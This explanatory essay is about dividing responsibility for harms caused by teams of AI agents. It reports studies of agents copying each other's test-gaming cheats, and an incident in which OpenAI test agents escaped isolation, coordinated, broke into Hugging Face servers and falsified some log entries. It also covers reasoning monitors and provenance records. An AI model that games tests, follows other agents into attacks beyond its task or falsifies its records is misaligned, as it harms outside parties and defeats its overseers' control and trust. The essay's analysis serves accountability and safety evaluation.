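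The step that explains a failure can be blameless, as when an agent makes a sensible choice with the information it has but still sends the team in the wrong direction. A developer wants to know about that step, but it is a poor reason to lower the agent's safety score. Conversely, a team can finish its task but harm someone along the way, and a search through only failed tasks would miss that harm.

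### Agents that cheat in bad company

Misconduct can spread among language-model agents through the record of earlier work, whereas one driver's carelessness seldom makes the next driver careless. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass the test.

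When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where agents could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If seeing a cheat never stops an agent from cheating, about 96% of the agents that cheated after seeing one (90 out of every 94) would not have cheated had they seen only honest work.

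Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. One explanation is that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission. Another is that the record shows agents a method that works, whatever its label. Vaid's results support both explanations, since agents copied accepted cheats more often but also copied many rejected ones.

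Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and none of it was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of influence than the team experiments provided, because Vaid planted one cheater in each network but did not control which other neighbours cheated. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

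An evaluator should hold an agent fully responsible for its own cheating, even if it behaves well alone and cheats only in such a group. The agent's instructions forbade the cheat, and refusing was possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The evaluator should treat the presence of the other agents as a test condition.

The choice of condition can change which model looks better. The table gives the share of agents that cheated in one of Vaid's experiments.

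| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |

GPT-4.1 cheated least when the record contained no accepted cheat, but GPT-5.6 Terra cheated less than GPT-4.1 when it contained one. If a fraction *p* of real teams had an accepted cheat on record, the expected cheating rates would be 9 + 77*p* percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 + 41*p* percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. These rates are equal at *p* = 0.22. An evaluator who doesn't know how common accepted cheats are should publish each model's rates with and without one, instead of an average.

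A score can also record what an agent does to others. In one experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and then to 2 after a second warning. An evaluator who counted only each agent's own cheating would give an honest agent the same score whether it warned its teammates or stayed silent. In another experiment, though, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

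That difference suggests that whoever wrote the faulty test and used it to decide which work to accept also contributed. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat, so the results do not show how often such chains begin in ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws in practice software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

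Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They tried to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

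Agents built on one another's discoveries. One found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, others reproduced it, and another went further and began to coordinate the rest. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one agent that hesitated over harming a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

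The table shows how much responsibility four scoring rules would assign to OpenAI and to an ordinary participant whose own work was not essential. The Shapley calculation assumes that the attack needed any 100 of the 700 agents, that all the agents were equally useful, and that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by itself.

| Rule | One ordinary participant | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Count the harm and divide it equally among participants | 1/700 of the intrusion | The whole intrusion, as operator of all 700 |
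| But-for cause | Nothing | The whole intrusion |
| Shapley value | About 0.02% | About 86% |
| Standard of care | A breach for joining | A breach if its precautions were inadequate |

#### Counting the intrusion

Equal division is easy to calculate, but it gives the agent that found the way in the same share as one that arrived late and achieved nothing. It also requires deciding whether to score each running copy or the model behind it, a choice that seldom matters for cars. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding up equal shares by model therefore assigns about 0.95 of an intrusion to the research model and 0.05 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning those shares into rates would require the number of runs of each model, the equivalent of miles driven, but OpenAI withheld some of the figures on how many agents it launched.

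#### Tracing its causes

An ordinary participant's decision to join was not a but-for cause of the harm, because hundreds of others would have continued if it had refused. But the agent that first found a way in was an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because others used its discovery. This holds even if another agent would have found the same thing an hour later, just as the faster of two snipers causes the death even if the slower one would otherwise have killed the victim.

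OpenAI's decisions pass the but-for test more easily, because there would have been no attack if it had stopped the tests. It is fairer to ask what reasonable precautions would have changed. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, during an earlier round of the same test, a security tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's technical report says that staff traced the activity to the test and to agents exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

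#### Dividing it

The Shapley figures come from imagining that OpenAI and the 700 agents join a group in random order. The group can prevent the attack once it includes either OpenAI or 601 agents, since with 601 agents in the group only 99 attackers would remain. OpenAI gives the group that ability if no more than 600 agents have joined before it. This is true of 601 of its 701 possible positions, so OpenAI's share is 86% and the agents split the other 14%.

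Those shares depend heavily on how many agents the attack needed, which nobody knows. If a single agent could have carried it out, OpenAI's share would be 99.9%. If it had needed all 700, OpenAI and every agent would each have a share of 1/701. An agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/700 in the first case and 1 in the second.

A penalty based on these shares would do little to discourage an individual agent. Penalizing every participant for the whole intrusion would not help either if the penalty stayed the same when one of them refused and the attack went ahead. Mu and Najib's method avoids this problem by assuming that agents outside the group being assessed would have tried to prevent the harm, but here over 90% of the established agents joined in.

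The problem largely disappears when the evaluator scores the model instead of each copy. Training changes how every later copy behaves. If the research model had been disposed to refuse, nearly all the attackers would have refused, and the attack would probably have failed. The model's disposition is therefore a but-for cause, even though no ordinary copy's decision was one.

#### Judging the conduct

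A standard of care gives each copy a reason to refuse even when refusing would not stop the others. The agents' instructions limited them to one intended flaw in a practice target, so attacking an outside company was a clear breach. An evaluator can hold each of the 700 responsible for that breach, and can assign more responsibility to agents that recruited others or organized their work. The agents that refused are evidence that the standard could be met. If an evaluator also expects agents that refuse to raise an alarm, the instructions would have to state that duty beforehand.

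METR reports that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents in some settings, so they may have taken messages from strangers as legitimate requests. This possible excuse would explain the conduct without making it acceptable, and it raises the question of the developer's responsibility.

The evidence against OpenAI comes mostly from its own account. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests two days later. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the research model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. Axios'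 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

In OpenAI's defence, the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and testing a model's most dangerous capabilities requires switching off the filters that would normally block them. The unknown flaws are a weaker defence after 5 July, because OpenAI then knew that agents in this test could break out of their limits, even if it did not know how they would do it next. The need to test dangerous capabilities justifies removing the filters but not leaving the agents unwatched, because monitoring their reasoning would not have made them less capable. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs in this way but not these tests.

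A later OpenAI experiment supports the view that the set-up mattered. In the same kind of test, the rate at which a model tried to compromise the systems around it could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Such reruns show how much a developer's choices contribute, although this one did not recreate the whole group. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so outsiders would need more evidence to judge whether the company took enough care.

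### How people assign cause to humans and AI systems

People who label failure logs or sit on juries bring intuitions about who caused what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of such intuitions with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which an AI system, a human user or both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100.

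When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and the user 42. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the AI 62 and the user 82. So participants gave more weight to the party that had chosen the harmful means, not simply to whoever acted last.

Raters also blamed humans more than AIs. In a reversed version, an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Raters gave the person an average blame score of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. An evaluator who uses human ratings as a scoring rule would thus assign less blame to an AI system than to a person for the same act.

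The fourth study added the AI's developer. When the developer had skipped security tests, participants rated its causal role about as highly as the AI's. Ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The scenario resembles the Hugging Face case, where the developer set a permitted goal and the agents chose the means, so the result suggests that many people would hold both the developer and the agents strongly responsible.

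Ratings also changed with the description of the system. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating was 25 in this version and 51 when the story presented the AI as one system, although the user asked only for money in both cases. Labels for a team of agents could shift in the same way if one developer's diagram shows two components and another's shows ten.

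These opinions about short fictional stories describe how people judge, which doesn't settle how a score should work. Evaluators can still use them to find where labels are likely to be biased, for instance by having people label the same log with the words "human" and "AI" swapped.

### Records that let an evaluator trace a harm

All of these methods need to know which agent did what, and what it had read beforehand. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that AI systems should produce this information continuously. Provenance here means a record that links each outcome to the components that contributed to it, and each component to the people or companies that built, deployed or maintained it. The measure of a party's causal contribution is

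contribution = P(harm given what happened) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Foreseeability depends on what a well-informed party in that position should have anticipated, so a company can't avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. If the shares add up to less than 1, the remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators and certification bodies, that could have provided the missing oversight.

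Suppose two companies operate the agents in the backup example. The false report and the unchecked deletion are both but-for causes, so each company's contribution is 1. If both companies could have foreseen the loss, they receive equal shares of responsibility. If the two companies' agents instead each send a command to wipe the same folder at the same moment, either command would have been enough without the other. As with the but-for test, neither command counts, so each company's contribution is 0 and institutions receive all the responsibility.

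The proposal works better for the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI operated all the agents. The evaluator can assess the company's decisions together and does not need to divide the harm among 700 copies.

Hu and colleagues call the contribution a "theoretical anchor" that nobody observes directly. They suggest estimating it from logs, permissions and reruns with one component changed. They also report preliminary experiments in which they estimated it while agents were still running, which would allow someone to intervene before the harm was complete.

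The METR investigation shows how difficult this is in practice. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, but they estimated that nearly a tenth of the relevant activity was missing, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries they found were small tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A provenance record is therefore of limited use unless it is kept where the agents cannot access it.

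Analysing the records was also a problem. METR's staff relied on AI agents to analyse most of the material, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

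Investigators cannot tell from logs of the incident alone why a model was disposed to behave that way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misconduct resulted from particular training runs that rewarded it, an inquiry that could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's records.
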